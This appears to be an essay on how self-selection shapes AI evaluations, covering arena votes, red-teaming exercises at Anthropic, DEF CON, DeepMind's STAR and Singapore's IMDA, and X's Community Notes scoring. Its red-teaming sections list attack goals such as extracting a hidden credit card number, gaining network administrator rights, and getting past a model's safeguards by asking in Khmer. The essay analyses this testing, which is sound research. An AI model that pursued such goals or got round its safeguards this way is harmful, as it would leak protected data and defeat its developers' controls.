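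Visitors are also reluctant to enter confidential or work-related material because the site may publish anything they type, so the data contain relatively little about law, healthcare or the internal business of companies. Termignon and colleagues add that visitors to an arena may write short prompts to test the models instead of entering real tasks, and that the site's publicity may encourage questions about French language and culture. They believe the visitors are unusually interested in AI and digital tools, but compar:IA doesn't collect data on age, occupation or education, so nobody can measure this skew or correct for it.

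On compar:IA, visitors sometimes choose the models too. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner, and in 19% of them the visitor had selected the pair. The probability of the pairing is unknown for those votes, so they lack the only weights an arena normally has.

In the same study, answers with more bold text were more likely to win, but the link was much weaker in conversations with several turns. Visitors chose how long to continue, so those who continued may have differed from those who stopped and asked different questions. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore do not treat the weaker link as an effect of the longer conversation, such as people paying less attention to formatting once they have read more.

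*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller arena for Basque, which compared models the team had adapted to Basque with one another and with commercial ones. The organisers offered rewards, and about 1,680 people expressed 12,890 preferences in 14 days. Participants had to register their education and language level, so the skew is on record. Most had a university degree and spoke Basque at a high or native level.

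The organisers offered prizes based on activity, which brought in more participants but also attracted dishonest ones who cared more about the number of votes than their quality. The team looked for them with automatic rules and manual checks, and banned those it found. Reweighting can't correct for careless votes, because they contain no information about the answers. If a fifth of all votes were random, a model that honest voters preferred 70% of the time would win only 66%, and every gap in the ranking would shrink. The effect would be the same if careless voters always chose the left-hand answer, as long as the platform placed the models at random.

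### Recruited participants who still choose their topics

Instead of relying on a public arena's visitors, an organiser can recruit participants, as the company Prolific does on a large scale in its HUMAINE project. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) paid 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models, recruiting from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns and then judged them. The researchers fitted an extended Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties and for differences between groups, and weighted the results to match the census.

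A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for instance, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. An arena with mostly young visitors would therefore rank it higher than a sample of the whole adult population would.

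Some of this movement is noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But every group supplied a similar number of comparisons, between 1,848 and 2,636, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why the figure for age is about twice the other two. The authors all work for Prolific, which is paid to supply research participants and benefits if developers come to distrust self-selected voters. They published the data, so others can check the result.

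HUMAINE's participants still chose what to talk about. An AI model classified 71.5% of the conversations as requests for information and 2.4% as requests for technical help. If only 2.4% of the visitors in the earlier example asked about coding, model A would get 41% of the votes. Census weighting would do little to change this, because it adjusts for who the participants are, not what they talk about. If older and younger people asked about different subjects, that could also explain part of the age difference.

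The weak link between identity and topic in PRISM suggests that this is only a small part of the explanation. But that result applies only partly to arenas. About 30% of the opening prompts did not fit any of the 22 topics, so the result is weak evidence about why people ask unusual questions. Kirk and colleagues also analyzed gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth, but not occupation or experience with chatbots, which probably most distinguish Arena's visitors from everyone else. A software developer and a nurse of the same age, gender and religion are likely to ask for different things.

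People with similar backgrounds can also have different tastes. Fradkin and colleagues used Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how much individual users valued accuracy, length, tables and other features. If each user were matched with a single model, 53% would get a different model from the one that suits the average user best. The matched models would win about 55% of comparisons against that average favourite, which is a modest gain. Still, the result suggests that a ranking depends on which individuals vote, even after the organiser has balanced their ages and ethnicities.

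### Voters who become harder to please

A "both are bad" vote is an absolute judgment, much like a thumbs-down. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used these votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* to find out whether voters' standards had changed. They analysed 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had stayed the same because their developers had either published the weights or offered a fixed, dated version.

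Voters rejected both answers 17.1% of the time on average. For the same pair of models, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

A natural explanation is that the pool of voters changed, perhaps because enthusiasts came first and sceptics later. If that were the only cause, each person would judge as before, and the total would rise only because harsher voters made up a larger share of the pool. Chen and colleagues could check this because the log contains a coded form of each voter's network address.

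| Votes compared, all on unchanged pairs | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 |
| Votes by the same voter at different times | 1.90 |
| Votes by the same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |
| First votes by newcomers, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

A changing pool of voters can't easily explain the second and third rows, since each voter is compared only with themselves. The third row has a wide margin of error because few voters saw the same pair again more than a month later. Newcomers may also have differed from earlier arrivals in other ways, so the changing pool could have added to the overall trend. But the unchanged models would probably have received worse verdicts even if the voters had stayed the same.

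Heavy users do not explain the rise either. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, but without them the rise was still 1.65 points a month. Harder questions don't seem to be the cause, because adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts only reduced the rise to 1.63 points a month.

The ranking of models was much more stable than the mix of votes. During 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month on unchanged pairs of models, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. That share had fallen in 2023, when there were far fewer votes and models.

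Voters' standards seem to have risen as models improved. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model on Arena in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so the rejection rate alone would not have shown the improvement.

Platforms can correct for the drift by keeping some unchanged models in circulation. Of 18 such models with many votes, 17 appeared to be getting significantly worse. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that change from the model's results. This cut the average apparent decline from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

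The log contains only the votes that people chose to cast. Suppose a visitor finds both answers bad in 20 comparisons out of 100 and votes every time, so the share of "both bad" votes is 20%. If the same visitor later stops voting on a quarter of the other 80, the share rises to 20 out of 80, or 25%, with no change in standards. Several people may also share a network address. The study is therefore strong evidence that a changing pool was not the only cause, but weaker evidence that each person's standards rose by the amount measured.

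### What visitors' own prompts add

An organiser could remove the visitor's choice of prompt by using a fixed list of questions. But once the list is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident, and a high score may then reflect memorisation. An arena gets new prompts every day, although Singh and colleagues found that about a fifth of the prompts in an average month between November 2024 and April 2025 were duplicates. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

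Visitors also bring questions that an organiser would not think of. Chiang and colleagues sorted Arena's prompts into 600 topics, the largest of which contained only 1% of the prompts. The topics include poetry, database queries and medical questions. If they appear in the wrong proportions, an organiser can reweight them afterwards, but reweighting can't add topics that nobody asked about.

The best argument for letting people write their own prompts is that they often know what a good answer looks like. A programmer can run the code, and someone planning a trip knows what they want from it. If the organiser assigned prompts at random, many voters would have to judge answers they could not understand, such as those about databases or legal contracts.

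The Basque arena offers some indirect evidence of this match. Its ranking of models had little relation to their average results on tests in English or Spanish, but it agreed well with their results on an English-language test of knowledge about the Basque Country. This is probably because participants asked about local culture, as Sainz and colleagues suggest. Basque speakers are well placed to judge answers to such questions, which an organiser would have missed by translating a standard set of English questions.

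People also ask questions because they don't know the answer. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students check a random sample of Arena votes using a search engine, spending three to five minutes on each. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Most of the gap between these rates came from voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. Voters gave GPT-4-Turbo a win rate of 81% against the much weaker Llama-2-13b, while the two students gave it 89% and 87%.

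Visitors' prompts are least useful for comparing how safe models are. HUMAINE's participants declared a tie on "trust, ethics and safety" in 65% of comparisons, but did so in only 10% when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely bring out differences in safety, though the models may also have been equally safe. Someone who asks for a recipe or a football score learns almost nothing about how a model would respond to a request for help with a crime. An organiser who wants to know that needs people who will make such requests on purpose.

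## Red teams that pick their own targets and red teams that are assigned them

Some organisers let red-teamers choose which harms to look for, some offer a list of tasks to pick from, and some assign each person a target at random. One large exercise of each kind has produced enough data to compare which harms the attempts targeted.

### Free choice: Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise at the AI company Anthropic in which 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to say something harmful. The researchers gave workers a short list of example topics, asked them to be creative and to keep to one topic per conversation, and encouraged them to choose topics within their own risk tolerance. Each task consisted of five conversations, usually on five different topics, and workers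 could do more than one task. The researchers assigned models at random, so workers could not choose which one to attack.

To see which topics people had picked, the researchers had reviewers label a random sample of 1,000 attempts with up to two of 20 topic tags. The most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying. Child abuse, self-harm, human trafficking, terrorism and animal abuse were less common. Workers may have avoided these subjects because they are upsetting, as the instructions allowed, or they may have followed the example topics or chosen whatever came to mind first. The reasons can't be determined from the tag counts alone.

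The choice of topic also affected how safe the models appeared. Workers rated about 35% of their attempts as successful, but requests for advice on violence seemed to work more often than attempts to elicit offensive language.

Some subjects were missing from the workers' data. The models were trained partly on Python code, but Ganguli and colleagues found no attempts to make them write harmful programs. Anthropic's staff also tested the models informally and found types of successful attack that do not appear in the data. Weighting the data can't fill such gaps. The researchers could have mentioned code in the instructions, but they prescribed little to encourage creativity and were unsure how much guidance was best.

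The best argument for letting arena users choose their own questions was that they often know what a good answer looks like. That argument is weaker for red-teaming. Some of Anthropic's red-team workers asked about making weapons or illegal drugs, and the researchers did not know whether those workers could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

### A few dozen people

Workers also chose how many attempts to make. About 50 of them made about 80% of the total, or roughly 620 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30.

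The effective number, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, can summarise this kind of concentration. If ten people each make a tenth of the attempts, the squared shares sum to 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, and the effective number is 10. If one of the ten makes 91% of the attempts and the others make 1% each, the sum is 0.829 and the effective number is only 1.2. For Anthropic's 324 workers, the effective number was at most about 77, which would require the busiest 50 to have split their 80% of the attempts equally and everyone else to have split the remaining 20% equally.

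Ganguli and colleagues repeated their analysis, adjusting for very prolific workers and for differences in skill, and their main results about which models were harder to attack held up. But the range of topics still depended largely on what a few dozen people thought of and were willing to write about. The researchers collected the data anonymously, so they could not check whether workers' backgrounds affected what they attacked.

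Paying workers by the set made some of their attempts less useful. Most workers came from the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, however long it took. Some quickly produced many near-identical attempts by swapping different words into one sentence pattern, which can enlarge a dataset without covering anything new.

### A menu: the DEF CON challenge

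In August 2023, 2,244 people attacked eight language models at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, contestants had 50 minutes and picked from 21 tasks of varying difficulty on a *Jeopardy*-style board. The organisers' initial statistics, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 17,469 conversations, or about eight per person, so most contestants can't have tried every task.

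An even split would have given each task 832 conversations. The table shows the four most popular tasks and the four least popular.

| What contestants had to get the model to do | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | 13.5% |
| Make a mistake in mathematics | 1,668 | 9.5% |
| Give them administrator rights on a company network | 1,378 | 7.9% |
| Claim to be human | 1,237 | 7.1% |
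| Misstate or invent a US law | 435 | 2.5% |
| Do something harmful in another language that it would not do in English | 414 | 2.4% |
| Give false information about citizens' rights | 275 | 1.6% |
| Treat majority and minority groups inconsistently | 191 | 1.1% |

The credit card task drew more conversations than the four tasks about prejudice, stereotypes, human rights abuses and inconsistent treatment of minorities, which had 2,213 combined. This may be because contestants at a hacker convention liked a task that resembled hacking. They could also easily tell whether they had succeeded by checking whether the number appeared, whereas showing inconsistent treatment takes at least two answers and some judgment.

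In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed six exercises, including this one and Anthropic's. They found that crowds with limited time typically focused on areas where attacks succeeded easily, and warned that harder areas may go completely untested.

The board did prevent that for the tasks on it. The effective number of tasks was about 15.6 out of 21, and even the least popular one had 191 conversations, while Anthropic's workers made no attempts on code. But a board only helps with the harms that its organisers put on it. They based this exercise on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, according to their later report, which is summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). None of the 21 tasks was specifically about weapons or self-harm, although two accepted any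 harmful response.

Contestants also chose which conversations to submit for judging. They submitted 6,384, and the judges accepted 2,702. The judges therefore accepted 42% of submissions (the organisers give 45%), or 15% of all conversations. Neither figure describes any particular model, because the results combine research models with little safety training from some companies and complete systems with extra safeguards from others.

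### Assignment: STAR

In *STAR* (2024), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to stop red-teamers from drifting towards familiar or easy targets. They point out that collecting more attempts is expensive and may only produce similar ones. They therefore had software write new instructions for each conversation by filling in a template at random.

The instructions told each red-teamer which rule to get the model to break, such as a ban on promoting hatred. They also set how hard to push and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a demographic group. Red-teamers chose the topic of the conversation, though they could ask for random suggestions, and decided when to stop. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 of these conversations with one proprietary model.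 The team paid them for their time, so they had no financial reason to rush.

Random assignment makes it possible to compare failure rates between groups. When red-teamers choose which group to target, a high failure rate for one group may only mean that more skilful or persistent people chose it. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference between races or between genders taken separately, but some combinations of race and gender fared worse than others. The model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Anthropic's free-choice exercise could have found such stereotypes, but could not have measured this difference reliably.

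Such comparisons need a lot of data. STAR combined four race labels with two gender labels, which makes eight combinations. Adding five age bands would make 40, with a fifth as many conversations for each. Red-teamers also have to keep every extra instruction in mind while they write, so the team stopped at five instructions.

Assignment also depends on who is available. STAR normally gave conversations about a group to annotators who belonged to that group. The team could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as it wanted, and these groups received less testing than planned.

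### How much ground each exercise covered

Weidinger and colleagues compared up to 4,000 randomly selected conversations from each of the three exercises. They added a fourth set, conversations from 2023 that real users of a proprietary model had flagged because the model did something undesirable. Software sorted all the conversations into 20 clusters by meaning, and reviewers named each cluster. The paper lists how many conversations each cluster contains from each source, which is enough to calculate two measures of coverage.

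The effective number of clusters, which is one divided by the sum of the clusters' squared shares, measures how widely an exercise spread its attempts. Anthropic's largest cluster held 21.2% of its conversations, which adds 0.045 to the sum. The squared shares of all 20 clusters add up to 0.120, so the effective number is 8.3. It would be 20 if the conversations were spread evenly.

The overlap measures how closely an exercise matched the conversations that users flagged. It is the sum, across all clusters, of the smaller of the two shares. For example, advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations but only 0.5% of Anthropic's, so that cluster adds 0.5 percentage points to Anthropic's overlap. The overlap ranges from zero, when the two distributions have no cluster in common, to 100%, when they are identical.

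| | Anthropic (free choice) | DEF CON (menu) | STAR (assignment) | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Racism | 2% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Creative writing, sexual content | 16% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Refusals and AI training | 3% | 18% | 1% | 11% |
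| Personal and financial data | 3% | 13% | under 1% | 1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | 13% |
| **Effective number of clusters, out of 20** | 8.3 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| **Overlap with flagged conversations** | 30% | 45% | 31% | – |

STAR had the narrowest spread of the three exercises and overlapped with the flagged conversations about as much as Anthropic's did. These figures show no gain in breadth, although the paper's abstract says its method improves coverage.

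Assigning targets gave STAR's organisers much more control over what was tested. Their instructions concentrated on hate speech and stereotypes, and 51% of STAR's conversations fell into the three clusters about gender and race bias, racism and hatred of demographic groups, compared with 15% of Anthropic's and 7% of DEF CON's. If the team had drawn its targets evenly from a much longer list of harms, the conversations would presumably have spread more widely. When targets are assigned, the breadth of the testing depends mainly on the organiser's instructions.

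The comparison is rough because the three exercises had different aims and used different models, and the clusters reflect the models' answers as well as the red-teamers' requests. Much of DEF CON's larger overlap comes from the cluster of refusals and talk about AI training. Without that cluster, the overlaps are 29% for Anthropic, 39% for DEF CON and 33% for STAR, so DEF CON's lead over STAR shrinks from 14 percentage points to 6. The clusters are also so broad that conversations about Black women and Asian women can fall into the same one, so the calculation does not reflect STAR's spreading of attempts across groups.

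Users choose which conversations to flag, so the flagged conversations are also a selected sample. Someone who asks for help with a crime and gets it has no reason to flag the answer, while someone who gets a poor recommendation does. A red team that looked for answers that help with crime could therefore overlap little with the flagged conversations and still be testing something important.

Even so, some of the gaps are large. Two clusters, one for advice and recommendations and the other for image analysis and software, made up 44% of the flagged conversations but only 100 of the three red teams' 11,626 conversations. This is partly because red-teamers can only test what the interface lets them do. STAR's interface, for example, did not allow document uploads, so no instructions could have led its red-teamers to test how the model handles an uploaded file.

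### Who attacks and who judges

Choosing a target and judging the result require different knowledge, and STAR tested whether belonging to the targeted group helps with either. Weidinger and colleagues expected members of a group to know the stereotypes about it better than outsiders, so they had members carry out half of the attacks on each group and outsiders the other half.

Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders in 29%. When any broken rule counted as a success, members succeeded in 41% and outsiders in 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that members were better attackers.

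Membership in the targeted group made more difference to the verdicts. In the paper's results table, annotators from that group found that the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases, against 39% for other annotators. The exact gap is uncertain because the paper's text gives 30% for the other annotators, while the table gives 41% for them on both hate speech and stereotypes. Most of the difference came from hate speech, where members found a violation in 50% of cases. Their figure for stereotypes was 44%, a small enough difference that it could be chance. Only 17% of the conversations had annotators of both kinds, so the comparison is mostly between verdicts on different conversations.

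The two kinds of annotator also seemed to object to different things. Members more often marked a conversation as a violation when the model referred to their group indirectly or repeated a supposedly positive stereotype. Outsiders more often marked one when the user said something offensive and the model failed to object. An organiser who drew annotators mainly from outside the targeted groups could therefore miss some failures that the red-teamers had found.

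In Anthropic's exercise, red-teamers chose their own targets and scored their own success. Ganguli and colleagues had three other people score 1,000 of the attempts. Even when scores were reduced to success or failure, agreement among all four scorers was only 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the difference in scores between topics may therefore come from how strictly the red-teamers who chose them judged the answers.

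*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied only members of a stereotyped group. The 20 participants were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans regard as inferior to those from prestigious universities in the capital. They drew on their own experience of discrimination to decide what to test. They reported stress and negative thoughts about their group, but also a sense of agency from protecting others. The study had no outsiders for comparison, so it can't show that this experience helped participants find more failures, and STAR's results are a reason to be cautious about assuming it did.

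The screening also affected who could take part. Among the 117 people who expressed interest, the researchers looked for those who could describe bad experiences with the stereotype and excluded seven who showed symptoms associated with trauma. Excluding those seven was a sensible way to protect them, but the screening left out people whom the stereotype had barely affected and perhaps some of those it had hurt most.

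Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that fixed instructions may make it harder for specialists to use what they know. A doctor who suspects that a model gives bad advice about a particular drug, for example, gains little from being told to test the model on something else. The team suggests giving specialists instructions as a starting point they can depart from, but it did not test how much following the instructions hinders their work.

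### How the instructions steer red-teamers

Even a free-choice exercise needs instructions, and whoever writes them influences what people try. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some covered any harmful behaviour, while others were limited to one area, such as medicine or cybersecurity. Some did not define what counted as harm.

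The researchers then ran a simulation to find out how much these differences matter. They took the instructions from five real human exercises, including Anthropic's, and had a language model rewrite them into 45 versions, targeting physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, each at three levels of detail. The same attacking model made 100 attempts with each version against each of five target models. Of these 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave a usable result.

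Attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined harm and 18.7% when they did not. As the instructions named a more specific harm, the success rate fell steadily for physical harm and autonomy, but for psychological harm it was highest at the most specific level.

Feffer and colleagues estimate that changing the kind of harm typically shifts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. Those factors would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%. A developer who gave red teams different instructions for each of two models could therefore mistake an effect of the instructions for a difference in safety.

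The attackers were models, which are very sensitive to wording, so the effects on people could be larger or smaller. The evidence on examples and definitions is also weaker than the number of attempts suggests, because those features came with the original texts and the comparison is between five sets of instructions that differ in many other ways.

The simulation also measured how often attempts succeeded, which is separate from how widely they ranged. Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely the organiser's decision and that an exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions left out. The human exercises are better evidence for the first conclusion. STAR's instructions put half of its conversations into three clusters that contained far fewer in the other exercises. The second conclusion is true of any test, whoever the attackers are.

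### Letting red-teamers help to write the list

An organiser can also ask the red-teamers what to put on the list before testing begins. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) did this for a challenge in November 2024, as its *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes. IMDA held online workshops with 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as culture and language, to discuss which kinds of bias to test. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, the workshops produced a list of the three main concerns for each country.

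This uses the experts' knowledge of where to look, and the fixed set of categories lets the organiser see which ones have had too few attempts. It can't reveal a bias that nobody raised in the workshops. A list also doesn't guarantee even coverage if people can still choose among its items, as DEF CON's figures show. The security company Gray Swan directed attention differently in a public contest in 2025, where the organisers released 44 harmful behaviours as targets in four waves. Gray Swan (2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts at them.

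DEF CON's organisers took a more open approach in August 2024, when 495 participants examined a single language model, OLMo, and wrote 200 reports of flaws (*To Err is AI*, 2024). A flaw was any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope stated in the model's documentation. Participants could look wherever they liked, but each report had to show a conflict with a claim in that documentation, which the organisers had deliberately filled with claims that no model could meet. They paid $7,400 in bounties. Other schemes offer rewards specifically for errors that a model's developers did not expect.

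An organiser drawing up a list of targets can easily overlook language. STAR tested its model only in English, and both STAR and Anthropic recruited only people in the United States. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) reports that getting a model to reveal protected information took just over an hour in English, but a simple question in Khmer worked at once. This is one case, so it doesn't show how often languages differ this much. But a team randomly assigned rules, uses and demographic groups would never have found it if every conversation was in English.

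Gaps in one exercise can also carry over to later ones. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study, found that practitioners who reuse existing attack datasets often inherit the original categories of harm. Anthropic published its workers' attempts so that others could study attacks and build automated red-teaming tools. Anyone who tests a new model with only those attempts will not test its ability to write harmful programs, because none of the 324 workers chose to try that in 2022.

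## Community Notes: volunteers who choose which posts and AI-written notes to judge

Volunteers on the social network X decide for themselves which posts need a correction and which corrections to judge, unlike red-teamers, whose organiser can tell them where to look. Since September 2025 X has also let AI systems write corrections, so the volunteers now rate AI-written corrections alongside human ones.

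X, then called Twitter, launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), contributors must have been active on X for six months and have a verified phone number and no record of breaking X's rules. They can write a short note on any post they find misleading, and other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful.

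X had published only 8.3% of Community Notes up to January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours, according to an analysis cited in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Most of the unpublished notes still needed more ratings.

### How X scores a note

Under a simple majority vote, whichever political side had more contributors could publish whatever it liked. X's algorithm instead tries to separate a note's helpfulness from its partisan appeal. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating as a sum:

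predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall mean. The rater intercept iᵤ measures how generous a rater is, and the note intercept iₙ measures how helpful a note is after accounting for the other terms. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on one scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from patterns of agreement between raters. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side of zero. Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the scale closely matches political ideology, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above it.

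Under the basic rule, X publishes a note if iₙ is above 0.4 and fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5. The table applies this rule to three invented notes with many ratings each. In these examples, the mean is 0.17, about the value the algorithm finds in the real data. The raters have average generosity, with factors of −1 on the left and +1 on the right.

| Ratings the note receives | Note intercept | Note factor | Published? |
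|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides rate it helpful | 0.83 | 0 | Yes |
| The right rates it helpful, the left not helpful | 0.33 | 0.50 | No |
| The right rates it helpful, nobody on the left rates it | 0.14 | 0.69 | No |

For the last note, the ratings show only that the intercept and the factor add up to 0.83. To choose among the possible pairs, the algorithm penalizes large values, five times as heavily for intercepts as for factors, so it attributes most of the praise to the note's viewpoint. The first and last notes may be equally good, but left-leaning contributors chose to rate only one of them.

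The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker explain that it pulls a note's intercept towards zero with the same force however many ratings the note has, while the opposing pull of the ratings grows with their number. Statisticians call this shrinkage. With the rest of the model fixed, the estimate is:

iₙ = *k* × *d* / (*k* + *c*)

Here *k* is the number of ratings, *d* is the average amount by which they exceed what the model would predict without the note's intercept, and *c* is the strength of the penalty, measured in ratings. If *d* is 0.5 and *c* is 5 (an invented value), the note scores 0.25 after five ratings, 0.33 after ten, 0.40 after 20 and 0.45 after 50. It needs more than 20 ratings to pass the threshold, even if *d* stays the same throughout.

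This is a sensible precaution against publishing a note because of a few early votes, but it makes a note's score depend partly on how many people chose to rate it. If contributors skip notes they consider poor, the ratings are also missing not at random, and the model can't correct for that. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), from the team that runs the system, mention in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that many notes have few ratings partly because contributors are free to skip them.

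### Partisans who pick their opponents' posts

Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied the Birdwatch pilot in 2022 and found that contributors mostly fact-checked tweets from the other party. According to MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022), Democrats were three times as likely to fact-check a Republican's tweet as a Democrat's. Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to fact-check a Democrat's tweet as a Republican's. Contributors also rated notes from their own party as helpful much more often. Democrats rated 83% of other Democrats' notes as helpful but only 43% of Republicans' notes, while Republicans rated 87% of other Republicans' notes as helpful but only 26% of Democrats' notes.

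The gap between 3 and 1.5 does not show which party's supporters posted more misleading tweets because, as with the chatbot's thumbs ratings, there are more unknowns than figures. If both sides preferred to fact-check opponents' tweets by the same factor, about 2.1, Republicans' tweets would have to attract 1.4 times as many fact-checks for other reasons. The figures fit equally well if the tweets were equally misleading and Democratic contributors were more one-sided.

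The researchers also asked professional fact-checkers to evaluate 57 of the tweets that contributors had flagged as misleading. At least one fact-checker agreed with the flag for 86% of the tweets. Requiring only one to agree is a lenient standard, and with so few tweets the margin of error is about plus or minus 9 percentage points. Still, the result suggests that partisans were mostly flagging tweets that were in fact misleading. Rand commented that the two sides might in effect police each other's content.

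Martel, Allen and colleagues, in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, tested this idea on a larger scale. They first showed 2,380 Americans the same 80 headlines, 20 about entertainment and 60 about politics. Half of the political headlines were false, and half favoured each party. Participants could flag any headline as false or misleading, but had to explain each flag in writing. The researchers measured political motivation by combining participants' knowledge of politics, the strength of their views and their dislike of the other party.

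They then analysed 4,442 flags from the first six months of Birdwatch and estimated how politically extreme contributors were from the accounts they followed. Two professional fact-checkers judged 461 of the flagged tweets. The table splits each group of people at the median.

| | Flags | Flags on false or misleading items | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, less motivated half | 5,305 | 3,265 | 62% |
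| Survey, more motivated half | 10,259 | 7,896 | 77% |
| Birdwatch, less extreme half (checked tweets) | 397 | 314 | 79% |
| Birdwatch, more extreme half (checked tweets) | 801 | 632 | 79% |

In the survey, someone who flagged headlines at random would have been right 37.5% of the time. The more motivated people put a larger share of their flags on headlines that favoured the other party, but they also flagged more of the false headlines that favoured their own party. On Birdwatch, the more extreme contributors were also more one-sided, and about as accurate as the rest.

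Raters also seem to put in much of their effort because they are free to go after opponents, and choice can motivate paid workers too. Even in the paid survey, 31% of participants flagged nothing. On Birdwatch, 74% of the 4,025 people admitted to the pilot never wrote a note. Excluding the more political half would have removed about 70% of the correct flags in the survey and two-thirds of the correct flags on the checked tweets. *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking*, a later version of the paper, reaches the same conclusion. Neither study manipulated motivation, so other differences between political enthusiasts and everyone else could explain part of the result.

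The survey is better evidence about accuracy because everyone saw the same headlines, and the researchers could count the false ones that people missed. On Birdwatch nobody knows which misleading tweets a contributor saw and ignored. The 79% may also be too high for flagged tweets in general. The checked sample included every tweet with at least three notes, plus 300 others picked at random, and tweets that several people flag are probably easier to judge.

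### Accurate flags and skewed coverage

Flagged posts can give a distorted picture of the platform even when the flags are accurate. Suppose there are 3,000 misleading posts, with 1,000 from supporters of party A, 1,000 from supporters of party B, and 1,000 advertising miracle cures. Most contributors want to correct party A, fewer want to correct party B, and hardly any care about miracle cures.

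| Source of posts | Misleading posts | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Accuracy of flags | Share of misleading posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 80% | 40% |
| Party B | 1,000 | 100 | 25 | 80% | 10% |
| Miracle cures | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 80% | 2% |

A fact-checker who examined only the flagged posts would find contributors equally accurate on every subject. Yet party A appears to spread four times as much misinformation as party B, and 98% of the misleading miracle-cure posts are unflagged. Political enthusiasm could produce such a gap on the real platform. Of the notes on the tweets Martel and colleagues checked, 79% were on posts mainly about politics.

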